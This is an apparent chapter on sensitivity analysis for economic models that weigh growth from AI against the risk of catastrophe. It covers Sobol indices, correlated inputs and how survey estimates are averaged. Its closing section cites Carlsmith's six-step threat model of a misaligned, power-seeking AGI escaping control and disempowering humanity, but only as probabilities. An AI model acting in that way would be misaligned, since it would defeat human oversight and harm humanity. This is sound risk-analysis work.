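Here E[Y | X] is the average result when X has a particular value and the other inputs vary as usual. If this average changes a lot as X changes, the index is high. The index is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned only the exact value of X.

The total-order index is

S_total = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y).

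The total-order index of an input X is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every input except X. It includes the effect of X alone, which the first-order index measures, and all of X's interactions with other inputs. If the inputs are independent and don't interact, the first-order indices add up to 1. If they are independent but do interact, the first-order indices add up to less than 1 and the total-order indices to more than 1, because each interaction counts towards the total-order index of every input involved. These rules don't hold for correlated inputs, which the next section covers.

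*Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) recommends the first-order index for choosing which input to measure better, and the total-order index for finding inputs that hardly matter. An input with a low first-order index may still have a large effect in combination with others, so that index alone is not enough to dismiss it.

### The running model by hand

In the running model, D = (1 − p)(1 + b) − 1. If p and b are independent, the variance of D has three parts:

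Var(D) = (1 − E[p])²Var(b) + (1 + E[b])²Var(p) + Var(p)Var(b).

The first part comes from b alone, the second from p alone and the third from their interaction. Suppose b is uniform between 0 and 0.5, and p is uniform between 0 and 20 percent. The variance of a uniform distribution is the square of its width divided by 12, so Var(b) is 0.0208 and Var(p) is 0.0033. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with p uniform between 0 and 50 percent.

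| Source of variance | p from 0 to 20% | p from 0 to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| b alone | 0.0169 (76%) | 0.0117 (26%) |
| p alone | 0.0052 (23.5%) | 0.0326 (73%) |
| Interaction | 0.0001 (0.3%) | 0.0004 (1%) |

The analyst should study the benefits of AI first under the narrow range and the danger first under the wide one. The two inputs contribute equally to the variance when the upper limit for p is one third. The ranking depends on how uncertain the analyst is about each input as well as on the model, so someone who has already studied the danger closely will get a different ranking from someone who has not.

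### Estimating the indices by sampling

Most models are too complicated for a formula like this, so analysts estimate the indices from simulations. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) describes a standard procedure.

1. Draw two independent sets of inputs, A and B, with N draws in each.
2. For each input, make a hybrid set by copying A and replacing that input's values with those from B.
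3. Run the model on A, B and every hybrid.
4. For the total-order index, take half the average squared difference between the results from A and the hybrid, and divide by the variance of the results.
5. For the first-order index, subtract each result in A from the matching result in the hybrid, multiply by the result in B, average these products, and divide by the variance.

Suppose the first draw in A has p = 5 percent and b = 0.4, which gives D = 0.33, and the first draw in B has p = 15 percent and b = 0.1. The hybrid for p combines 15 percent with 0.4, which gives D = 0.19. The difference of 0.14 comes from p, the only input that changed, and half its square is 0.0098. Over many draws with the narrow range for p, half the squared difference averages 0.0053. Dividing that average by the variance of 0.0222 gives a total-order index of 24 percent.

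Hart and Gremaud's printed formula for the first-order index swaps A and B, so an analyst who used it would get the share of variance due to all the other inputs together. *sensobol* (2021), a package for the statistical language R, calculates both indices, and its default total-order formula is the one given here.

With k inputs, the procedure takes (k + 2)N runs. Ten inputs and 10,000 draws need 120,000 runs, compared with 21 for a tornado chart. Morris screening needs fewer runs than this procedure. It changes inputs one at a time and repeats this from several random starting points. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (Radaideh and Radaideh, 2019) gives the number of runs as k + 1 for each starting point, or 220 for ten inputs and 20 starting points. Morris screening can identify inputs that have little effect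 on the output, but it does not calculate how much of the variance each input accounts for.

An analyst could also calculate an index for every combination of inputs. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) notes that k inputs have 2^k − 1 such indices, or 1,023 for ten inputs, so most analysts report only the first-order and total-order ones. Computing time is rarely a problem for the small models in this literature, but it can be for large climate models.

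### Jones's condition for spending nothing

No published variance decomposition appears to exist for a model that weighs growth from AI against extinction. Jones does not report one for his ten million draws, and *The Economics of p(doom)* instead shows the effects of different inputs in tables. The decomposition below is therefore new, but it uses Jones's model and distributions.

In his spending model, the best budget is zero when the first dollar returns less than a dollar. In consistent units, that return is

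−ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × v,

where v, the value of remaining life in years of consumption, depends on today's value of life and on the number of years until the risk falls due. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Since Jones draws the inputs independently, the variance of the sum is the sum of the separate variances, with no interactions.

| Input | Jones's range | Variance of its logarithm | Share of total |
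|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0 to 0.99 | 1.61 | 43% |
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 0 to 2% | 1.00 | 27% |
| Removable share, φ | 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 27% |
| Value of life | $5 million to $15 million | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| Years until the risk falls due | 5 to 20 | 0.04 | 1% |

Effectiveness, risk and the removable share together account for about 96 percent of the variance. Jones reaches a similar conclusion without decomposing the variance. He finds that spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and spending is also ineffective. To explain his condition, he replaces −ln(1 − ξ) with ξ, which is accurate only for small values. With that approximation, the three inputs would each account for 32 percent of the variance.

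The value of life has a small share in this table because Jones's highest value is only three times his lowest, whereas the ranges for the three leading inputs all start at zero. As a number approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so draws near zero add a great deal of variance. The small share therefore does not show that the value of life hardly matters. If the value of life were uniform between zero and $20 million, with the same mean of $10 million, its share would rise to 22 percent. If the risk instead ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, which is the same range relative to its mean as Jones uses for the value of life, its share would fall from 27 to 3 percent. The inputs that Jones held fixed, such as risk aversion, have shares of zero because they do not vary.

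The decomposition also doesn't measure the size of the return. Jones's alternative simulation raises the upper limit on risk from 2 to 10 percent, which multiplies every draw of the risk by five. That adds the same constant to every logarithm, so the shares don't change, even though the mean best budget in his results more than doubles. The mismatch in units is just as hard to detect here, because it could affect only the share for the number of years, which is about 1 percent with or without the mismatch.

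### The ranking depends on the output

The results also depend on whether the analyst decomposes the variance of the first dollar's return or of its logarithm. Without the logarithm, interactions account for 40 percent of the variance, because the return is large only if the risk is high and spending reduces it effectively. The value of life then has a first-order index of 3 percent but a total-order index of about 10 percent.

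Ranking the inputs by their effect on the best budget gives yet another order. Jones reports the best budget for a low, middle and high value of each input, with the others at baseline. The table shows how much variance these three values produce in the budget and in the logarithm of the return, assuming each value is equally likely. The budget figures use his published results and ignore interactions between inputs.

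| Input | Share of variance in the log return | Share of variance in the best budget |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 41% | 10% |
| Removable share | 21% | 32% |
| Risk without spending | 20% | 31% |
| Value of life | 13% | 20% |
| Years until the risk falls due | 6% | 7% |

Effectiveness ranks first for variance in the first dollar's return but fourth for variance in the best budget, because the return always rises with effectiveness, while the best budget rises and then falls. With consistent units, the best budget would be zero in all of these cases, so there would be no variance to attribute to the inputs.

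Decomposing the welfare from a single policy can be misleading, because some inputs affect both policies equally. Suppose the analyst also thinks the quality of life under a pause could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times the assumed level. Racing multiplies that quality by (1 − p)(1 + b). With the narrow range for p, quality of life under a pause accounts for 81 percent of the variance in welfare under racing. But it can never change which policy is better, so an analyst choosing between the policies should decompose the difference in welfare between them.

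The analyst can also decompose the recommendation by recording 1 for each draw in which racing is better and 0 for each draw in which pausing is better. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) calls this kind of approach target sensitivity analysis. Engineers use it to learn which inputs determine whether a system fails.

| Range of p | b alone | p alone | Interaction |
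|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 53% | 12% | 35% |
| 0 to 50% | 15% | 54% | 31% |

The interaction accounts for about a third of the variance here, compared with at most 1 percent of the variance of D. Whether a 15 percent chance of catastrophe rules out racing depends on whether b is above 0.18, so knowing p alone often doesn't settle the recommendation. With the narrow range, p has a first-order index of 12 percent and a total-order index of 47 percent.

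*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) generated 1,000 random test functions with up to 100 inputs. The functions' first-order indices typically added up to about 0.8, so interactions accounted for about a fifth of the variance. On average, only 10 to 20 percent of the inputs had a total-order index above 0.05.

*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) describes a simpler method for yes-or-no results, Monte Carlo filtering. The analyst sorts the draws by outcome and compares the inputs in the two groups. With the narrow range for p, b is below 0.25 in every draw in which pausing wins and in 35 percent of the draws in which racing wins. b separates the groups better than p does, since the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions is 0.74 for b and 0.35 for p.

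The closest published example for AI also has a yes-or-no result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. This requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research it produces from the same computing power, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. Both are fast enough in 49 percent of 200,000 draws.

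Learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 percent of the variance (its first-order index), while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs, which brings its total-order index to 76 percent. Acceleration occurs in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

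Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete has an index of 0.00, even though acceleration in the model requires it. Tadepalli gives the growth rate a narrow range, with the highest value only 1.5 times the lowest, compared with nearly five times for efficiency. The condition that the rate affects also holds in 85 percent of draws, so a somewhat faster or slower rate seldom changes the outcome. Tadepalli concludes that measuring efficiency has the highest value of information. However, value of information (covered in a later section) depends on whether the measurement would change a decision, and the model includes neither a catastrophe nor a choice of policy.

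### When variance is a poor guide

Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme results can determine the ranking. In the running model with p between 0 and 50 percent, p alone accounts for 73 percent of the variance of D and b alone for 26 percent. If b instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 34, the value implied by Bostrom's life-expectancy figures, and is otherwise still uniform between 0 and 0.5, b's share rises to 92 percent and p's falls to 5 percent. A simulation with 1,000 draws has a 37 percent chance of missing the rare case, and would then give roughly the original ranking. If the variance is infinite, as it can be for the value of a very long future, the indices do not exist, but a simulation will still produce numbers for them.

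Moment-independent measures avoid this by comparing whole distributions. The analyst fixes an input at one value, measures how much the distribution of results changes, and averages that change over the input's possible values. Three common versions differ in how they measure the change.

- **The delta index** is half the area between the two probability density curves.
- **The PAWN index** is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
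- **Mutual information** is the reduction in entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is.

The choice of sensitivity measure can change which input ranks first. Chen and Li (2024), in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model*, studied a model of Australian forest fires that spread much faster once the wind exceeds 5 km an hour. With an average wind of 4.7 km an hour, most simulated fires are slow and a minority are very fast. Wind speed has a total-order Sobol index of 0.92, against 0.10 for humidity, because fixing the wind at its average removes the fast fires and cuts the variance from 246 to 20. Mutual information and PAWN rank humidity first because it affects the slow fires too. The delta index ranks wind first, but by a smaller margin, 0.35 to 0.19. A cost-benefit model in which the danger from AI jumps once systems pass some level of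 capability could produce the same disagreement.

Strong skew can also hide a difference between inputs. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) describes a heavy-tailed example in which two inputs have equal total-order Sobol indices, although one changes the distribution of results more.

These measures also have drawbacks. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* notes that a statistical distance is harder to interpret than a share of variance. *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2019) warns that the analyst's technical choices can affect PAWN's results, but says such measures can still be useful when a model's results have long tails.

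A newer family of indices measures how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other. *gsaot* (Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2025) calculates these indices from ordinary simulation draws, without hybrid sets, and allows for correlated inputs. But if it measures work by squared distance, it divides by twice the variance, so heavy tails are still a problem.

For a decision based on expected welfare, ignoring rare cases can be as bad as letting them dominate. In the example with b = 34, the rare case can change the delta index of either input by at most 0.003. If its probability were 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 1,000, it would make racing better than pausing on average, but it would still change the delta index by less than 0.01. An analyst who relied on that index would see almost no sign of the case that determines which option is better. In situations like this, it is better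 to report the rare outcome separately, with its probability and its effect on the mean, than to look for a single index that covers everything.

### How the indices change with the distributions

An input's share of the variance depends on the probabilities assigned to the values in its range as well as on the range's limits. In the earlier simulation of the running model, where p was 1, 5 or 30 percent, p alone accounts for 51 percent of the variance and b alone for 48 percent. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the highest value of p to the lowest leaves the range unchanged but lowers p's share to 37 percent and raises b's to 63 percent, which reverses their ranking.

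Hart and Gremaud developed a method to search for such reversals. It finds the small change in the input distributions that most alters a chosen index, and recalculates all the indices by reweighting the existing draws, so it needs no further model runs. They tested it on a model of how a pollutant spreads, with nine inputs that could each vary by up to 30 percent from a central estimate. The strength of the pollution source had the highest total-order index under uniform distributions but fell to fifth under the least favourable change. Three inputs with very low indices stayed low throughout.

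A companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), changes the joint distribution of all the inputs, which also allows for correlations that the analyst had ignored. It recommends checking both the size of each index and its size relative to the others, since correlation can lower all the indices without changing their order.

Both methods change the weights inside the ranges but not the ranges themselves, so applying them to Jones's simulation could not include a value of life below $5 million, such as Chevalier's $0.75 million. Hart and Gremaud suggest starting with a wide range and giving most of the probability to values near the central estimate. The analyst still has to choose the width of the range, and for most inputs in models of AI catastrophe there is little evidence to settle that choice.

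## Correlation between the growth benefit and the danger

The simulations so far drew the chance of catastrophe, p, and the growth benefit, b, independently. But the two may well be positively correlated, because the abilities that would let AI speed up research and production could also let it escape human control. If they are, an analyst who draws them independently will overestimate the value of racing, even if both distributions are correct.

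### Capability and alignment

Jones writes in his 2023 working paper that AI seems most likely to pose an existential risk in the world where it could raise living standards most. In SIEPR's account he is more tentative: "Maybe those two things go together." He also expects that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent a year would find cures for major diseases, which would further increase the benefit in that world.

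Differences in alignment, meaning how reliably an AI system does what people intend, push the correlation in the negative direction. Firms can hand more work to a system they trust, so a well-aligned system would bring more growth and less danger. Growth might also reduce the danger directly, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue.

The sign of the correlation therefore depends on what the analyst is unsure about. An analyst who doubts whether AI will ever be very capable should expect p and b to rise and fall together, while one who is confident that AI will be very capable but has no idea whether it will be aligned should expect a high p to come with a low b.

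### The covariance term

The covariance of p and b is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive when above-average values of p tend to come with above-average values of b. Multiplying out the running model gives D = b − p − pb, and the average of pb is E[p]E[b] + Cov(p, b), so

E[D] = E[b] − E[p](1 + E[b]) − Cov(p, b).

Without the last term, this is the result for independent inputs. A negative correlation therefore always raises the expected value of racing, and a positive one always lowers it by concentrating the danger in the futures where people have the most to lose.

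Suppose a weak-AI world (p = 2 percent, b = 0.05) and a strong-AI world (p = 40 percent, b = 0.5) are equally likely. An analyst who draws p and b separately gets four combinations instead of two.

| p | b | D | Probability if drawn separately | Probability if drawn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.029 | 25% | 50% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.470 | 25% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.05 | −0.370 | 25% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.5 | −0.100 | 25% | 50% |
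| **Average D** | | | **0.007** | **−0.036** |

When the growth benefit and the danger are drawn separately, racing has the better average outcome only because half of the draws describe worlds that the analyst considers impossible. In one of these worlds, AI is powerful and almost harmless, and in the other it is nearly useless but deadly. The harmless world raises racing's average by more than the deadly one lowers it.

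Even a weak correlation can change the advice. With these values, pausing is better once the correlation exceeds 0.17, which happens when p and b are both high or both low in more than 58 percent of cases.

Adding alignment to the model can make racing the better choice again. Suppose the strong AI is equally likely to be aligned, with p = 5 percent and b = 0.8, or misaligned, with p = 75 percent and b = 0.2. In the strong-AI world, p still averages 40 percent and b still averages 0.5, but D now averages 0.017 over all the worlds, which favors racing.

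An analyst can sometimes show that the correlation cannot change which option is better, because the covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the earlier simulation, where p was 1, 5 or 30 percent and b ranged from 0.02 to 0.54, that product is 0.017. Racing was ahead by 0.178, so no correlation could have reversed the result.

### Correlation in Jones's models

The covariance also depends on how widely b varies, and in Jones's richer model that variation depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Suppose γ = 2 and AI is equally likely to be weak, with no benefit or risk, or strong, with 10 percent growth and all of the risk. If strong AI only makes people richer, the largest acceptable average risk is 2.4 percent, compared with 2.5 percent if the risk were unrelated to the AI's strength. If strong AI also halves mortality, the largest acceptable average risk is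 14.5 percent, compared with 17.0 percent if the risk were unrelated.

In his simpler model, a positive correlation between the growth rate and the hazard rate makes the advice more stable. Society should stop once the value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. A more capable AI that doubles growth to 20 percent and the hazard to 2 percent leaves this ratio at 10. Under logarithmic utility, society should still stop when consumption has risen 55-fold, after accepting the same 33 percent risk of extinction, but it reaches that point in 20 years instead of 40. Drawing the two rates independently would also produce some cases where society should never start, and others where it should run the AI for 70 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction.

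### The climate beta

Climate economists have studied a similar question, whether climate change does more damage in futures where people are richer. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) measures this with the climate beta, the percentage by which the benefit of cutting emissions rises when consumption is 1 percent higher. If the beta is negative, cutting emissions works like insurance, because it helps most when people are poor. If it is positive, cutting emissions helps most when people are rich.

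As with AI, there are reasons to expect the climate beta to be either positive or negative. When productivity grows faster than expected, people consume more but also emit more. Each further degree of warming does more harm than the last, so avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth more. Most models also treat damage as a share of output, so a richer economy loses more at any given temperature. But if the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than expected, damage is higher and makes people poorer. Earlier studies that treated damage as the only uncertain input therefore found a negative beta.

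Dietz and colleagues ran a version of Nordhaus's DICE model 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs. The beta was 0.95 for benefits in 2025 and 0.97 in 2065, then fell to 0.85 in 2115 and 0.49 in 2215 if the world did little to cut emissions. It was positive because of productivity shocks, and with those shocks alone it stayed slightly above 1. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity lowered it most.

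A positive beta weakens the case for cutting emissions by justifying a higher discount rate, because the benefits come mostly when people are rich and value them less. But it also raises the expected benefits, and Dietz and colleagues find that this second effect is stronger. The running model keeps only the effect on the size of the loss, because b already accounts for money being worth less to rich people.

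They could estimate the productivity shocks from British and American data going back to 1820, though they call the evidence on how damage grows with income very thin. No comparable record shows how dangerous AI systems become as they grow more capable, so an analyst has to choose the correlation by judgement.

### Drawing inputs together

Dietz and colleagues drew their ten inputs independently, and the correlation arose inside the model because productivity affected both consumption and emissions. An analyst of AI can do the same by drawing capability first and calculating p and b from it. Suppose capability is uniform between 0 and 1, and that as it increases, p rises linearly from 2 to 40 percent and b from 0.05 to 0.5. The means of p and b are the same as in the two-world example, but D averages −0.007 instead of −0.036 because most draws now fall between the extremes. The analyst could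 add a separate draw for alignment that raises b and lowers p. This approach makes the reason for the correlation explicit, but requires guessing how strongly each cause affects each input.

An analyst without such a causal account can choose a rank correlation, which measures whether high values of one input tend to accompany high values of another, whatever the shapes of their distributions. *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (Iman and Conover, 1980) describes a way to produce one.

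1. Draw N values of each input independently.
2. For each input, make a column of the numbers 1 to N in random order, then combine the columns so that they have the desired correlation.
3. Rearrange each input's values so that their order from smallest to largest matches the order in its column.

The method changes only which values appear together, so every input keeps the distribution the analyst chose. If we rearrange the five draws from the earlier Monte Carlo table so that p and b rise together, the mean of D falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Iman and Conover tested the method on a waste-disposal model with 15 inputs. With only 100 draws, all 105 pairwise correlations came within 0.036 of their targets.

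A copula specifies the whole pattern of dependence, including how often extreme values occur together. To use the common Gaussian copula, the analyst draws two correlated values from normal distributions, converts each to a percentile, and looks up one percentile in the distribution of p and the other in the distribution of b. This copula makes joint extremes rare. With a correlation of 0.5, when one input is in its top 5 percent, 24 percent of the time the other is too. For the top 0.1 percent, the figure is only 5 percent. An analyst who thinks the most capable systems would almost certainly be the most dangerous needs a different copula. In the running model, the choice of copula affects the average of D only through the covariance, but it can matter more in models with sharp thresholds.

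### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

Correlation also undermines the Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the results among the inputs. The next table uses the values from the two-world example and varies the correlation between p and b.

| Correlation | First-order index (p, b) | Total-order index (p, b) | Shapley effect (p, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64%, 34% | 66%, 36% | 65%, 35% |
| 0.6 | 46%, 3% | 97%, 54% | 72%, 28% |
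| 1 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 50% |

With independent inputs, the first-order indices add up to 98 percent, and the missing 2 percent is the interaction. At a correlation of 0.6, they add up to 49 percent. The formula for D hasn't changed, so an analyst would be wrong to apply the usual rule and attribute the missing 51 percent to interactions. The index for b is low because a high b now usually comes with a high p, which cancels most of b's effect on D.

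At a correlation of 1, learning either input reveals the other, so each first-order index is 100 percent. Each total-order index is zero, because once we know one input, the other adds nothing. The usual rule of ignoring inputs with a total-order index of zero would therefore remove both. Hart and Gremaud point out that an input's total-order index still measures something narrower, the error in the best approximation of the result that leaves that input out.

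Shapley effects resolve the contradiction by dividing the variance differently. Suppose the analyst learns the inputs one at a time and records how much more of the variance each one explains. That amount depends on the order, so an input's Shapley effect is its average over all possible orders. With two inputs, this is the average of the first-order index, for learning the input first, and the total-order index, for learning it last. At a correlation of 0.6, the Shapley effect of p is therefore (46 + 97)/2, or 72 percent of the variance.

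Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommend Shapley effects partly because they can never be negative, unlike some earlier indices for dependent inputs. The effects also always add up to 100 percent. But Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, show that an input can get a share even if it doesn't appear in the model. If the result depends only on capability, a benchmark score whose correlation with capability is 0.6 gets 18 percent. That is reasonable if the analyst wants to know what to measure, but it doesn't mean that changing the score would change the outcome.

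Shapley effects are also a poor guide to how much measuring an input would reduce the uncertainty. In the last row of the table, each input gets 50 percent, although learning either one would remove all the uncertainty. An analyst choosing what to study should therefore report the first-order indices as well.

Shapley effects take a lot of computation because they depend on every combination of inputs. Iooss and Prieur describe reducing the computation by randomly sampling orderings of the inputs and by replacing a slow model with a fast approximation.

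### Risk and the effectiveness of safety work

The same problem affects Jones's model of safety spending, which multiplies the risk by the share of it that spending could remove. If AI is very hard to make safe, the risk is high and safety research can remove little of it. The risk and the removable share are then negatively correlated, so his independent draws overstate the value of spending.

In the earlier case, the risk without spending is uniform between 0 and 10 percent, and the best single budget, in consistent units, is 6.4 percent of GDP. If the highest risks always come with the smallest removable shares, the average removable risk falls by a third and the best budget falls to 3.7 percent. With Jones's original 2 percent limit on the risk, the same pairing lowers the first dollar's average return from 58 to 39 cents, so the best budget is still zero.

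The correlation could also be positive. If AI is dangerous mainly because developers have neglected simple precautions, a high risk would come with a large removable share of that risk. In the most extreme case, the average removable risk is a third higher than if the two were independent, and the best budget with a 10 percent limit on the risk rises to 8.5 percent of GDP.

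## The share of draws that favour a policy, and its expected value

Once an analyst has sampled all the inputs jointly, the easiest result to report is the share of draws in which each policy performs best. But a policy can perform best in most draws and still be the worse choice, because the share doesn't measure how much better or worse it performs in each draw.

Suppose b = 0.1, and p is 2 percent in 80 percent of draws and 60 percent in the rest. Racing is better than pausing by 0.078 when p is low and worse by 0.56 when p is high. Racing is therefore better in 80 percent of draws, but the mean of D is 0.8 × 0.078 − 0.2 × 0.56, or about −0.05, so pausing has the higher expected value.

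With two policies, racing is better in most draws whenever the median of D is positive, but it has higher expected welfare only when the mean is positive. The median and the mean can have opposite signs if a few draws are extreme, as they often are in models of catastrophe. Extreme draws can also favour racing. If p is 10 percent, and b has a 95 percent chance of being 0.02 and a 5 percent chance of being 34 (Bostrom's implied value), racing is worse in 95 percent of draws but far better on average.

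### Acceptability curves in health economics

Health economists usually deal with this problem by plotting a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve, which shows the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at each price a health service might pay for an extra year of life. OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019) traces the curve to a 1994 article by Ben van Hout and three co-authors.

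Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues, in *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (2006), construct such a curve from a trial of 4,060 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Drugs that control the heart's rate cost $5,077 less per patient than drugs that control its rhythm. Patients on rate control also lived 0.08 years longer on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. Resampling the trial data 10,000 times gave 10,000 pairs of cost and survival differences. For each dollar value placed on a year of life, the height of the curve is the share of pairs in which rate control is more cost-effective. The share is 100 percent if a year of life is valued at nothing, because rate control saved money in every resample. It is 99.94 percent at $50,000 a year, and it approaches 98.3 percent as the value rises without limit and only survival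 matters.

In that trial the average and the share favour the same treatment, but they can favour different ones. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, explain that the treatment most likely to be cost-effective may not have the highest average net benefit (the value of the health gained minus the cost). They propose a frontier that they consider more relevant to decisions. For each price put on health, it shows the probability that the treatment with the highest average net benefit is in fact the one with the highest net benefit.

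Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argues that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest mean net benefit even if its advantage is not statistically significant. The service has to provide some treatment, and keeping the old one can also be a mistake. The probability of error matters instead for deciding whether to pay for more research.

We can draw the same curve for racing by varying b and holding the two values of p fixed. The last column of the table gives the frontier.

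| Gain from racing, b | Draws in which racing is better | Better policy on average | Draws that favour that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 0% | Pause | 100% |
| 0.02 to 0.157 | 80% | Pause | 20% |
| 0.157 to 1.5 | 80% | Race | 80% |
| Above 1.5 | 100% | Race | 100% |

The share is 80 percent throughout the two middle rows, but the advice reverses at b = 0.157. An analyst who reported only the share would miss this reversal.

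With more than two policies, the shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the options. If racing is best in 45 percent of draws, a one-year pause in 30 percent and a two-year pause in 25 percent, racing has the largest share even though a pause is best in 55 percent. *Beyond the cost‐effectiveness acceptability curve* compares seven treatments for varicose veins. The treatment with the highest average net benefit, when a year of healthy life is valued at £20,000, is best in only 54 percent of draws.

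### What "most cases" means in Jones's simulation

Jones writes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI safety is desirable "in most cases". In his simulation, the best budget is at least that large in 65.1 percent of draws and zero in 33.1 percent. If we accept his units, a planner who knew the inputs would usually spend something, and the result does not come from a few unusual draws. But a planner who doesn't know the inputs can't choose a budget from these shares alone, because they count a draw in which spending is slightly wasteful as much as one in which it is extremely valuable.

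The first dollar spent can lose at most a dollar, but with consistent units and a ten-year period, it returns about $17 in the most favourable draw. Spending can therefore be worthwhile on average even if it loses money in most draws. If the risk is uniformly distributed with a mean of 1.7 percent, the point at which some spending becomes worthwhile, the first dollar pays for itself in only about 29 percent of draws.

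The best budget is therefore close to becoming positive, even though spending nothing is still best in seven draws out of ten. With Jones's 2 percent limit on the risk, the best budget is zero because the first dollar's average return is low, and counting draws does not measure that return.

The "cases" are combinations of inputs that Jones chose to consider, weighted by his uniform distributions. The 65 percent share therefore reflects those distributions and the model, not observations of how often safety spending is worth its cost.

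### Bates's survey of the steps to catastrophe

The clearest dispute over medians and means in this field is about the probability of catastrophe itself. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the route to an AI catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities, getting about 5 percent by 2070. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, replaced Carlsmith's single guesses with answers from 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic. Fourteen of these readers described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates asked about an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) permanently disempowering humanity, which need not involve extinction, given that someone builds an AGI.

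| Step, given all the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gains the means to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
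| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. Each draw multiplies six answers, one picked at random from the respondents' answers to each question. More than half of the 5,000 draws gave a risk below 3 percent, but a minority gave very high risks, which raised the arithmetic mean to 9.65 percent. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of the odds, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability.

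Most draws are low because one low answer makes the whole product low. High answers cannot offset it, since a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. For example, four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give a product of 1.3 percent.

This skew does not reduce the expected risk. When the answers are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. A reader of *Dissolving AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out, and Bates confirmed that multiplying the six arithmetic means gives 9.74 percent. Missing survey answers probably explain the small difference from 9.65 percent. The drop from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore reflects different ways of averaging the same answers. The 18.7 percent comes from taking the geometric mean of odds for each of the six questions and then multiplying the results, while the 1.6 percent comes from multiplying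 first and then taking the geometric mean.

The choice between racing and pausing should depend on the arithmetic mean of p, because expected welfare is linear in p. If disempowerment counts as a total loss and b is 0.1, racing has a net value of 0.082 at a risk of 1.6 percent but −0.006 at 9.65 percent. Racing would be better than pausing in most draws but slightly worse on average.

One reader made the same point with a bet. Suppose a probability is equally likely to be 1 or 49 percent, and a bet pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 otherwise. The mean probability is 25 percent, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds implies a probability of about 9 percent, and anyone relying on it would decline the bet. Another reader noted that the 7.6 percent of draws with a risk above 35 percent alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, which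 is more than 1.6 percent.

Bates replied that no single average can replace the distribution and that people can reasonably disagree about which average to use. The geometric mean of odds is arguably suitable for combining forecasts from people with similar expertise. One reader suggested using it to pool different people's answers to each question, then taking the arithmetic mean over the resulting distribution to decide how to act. That seems the best way to reconcile the two positions.

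### Objections to the draws themselves

Other objections question whether the draws represent anyone's beliefs. Each draw combines answers from different people, so it can pair an optimist's view of one step with a pessimist's view of the next. If half the respondents answer 90 percent to two questions and the other half answer 10 percent to both, the product of the two answers averages 25 percent when answers are mixed across people, but 41 percent when each person's answers are kept together. In Bates's survey, ten people gave at least one answer below 10 percent, and five of them gave more than one. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation, and that almost every respondent put the risk above 1.6 percent.

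A few very low answers also have a large effect on the headline figure, which rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent when Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates. The remaining answers differed by a factor of ten or more on only one step, whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI.

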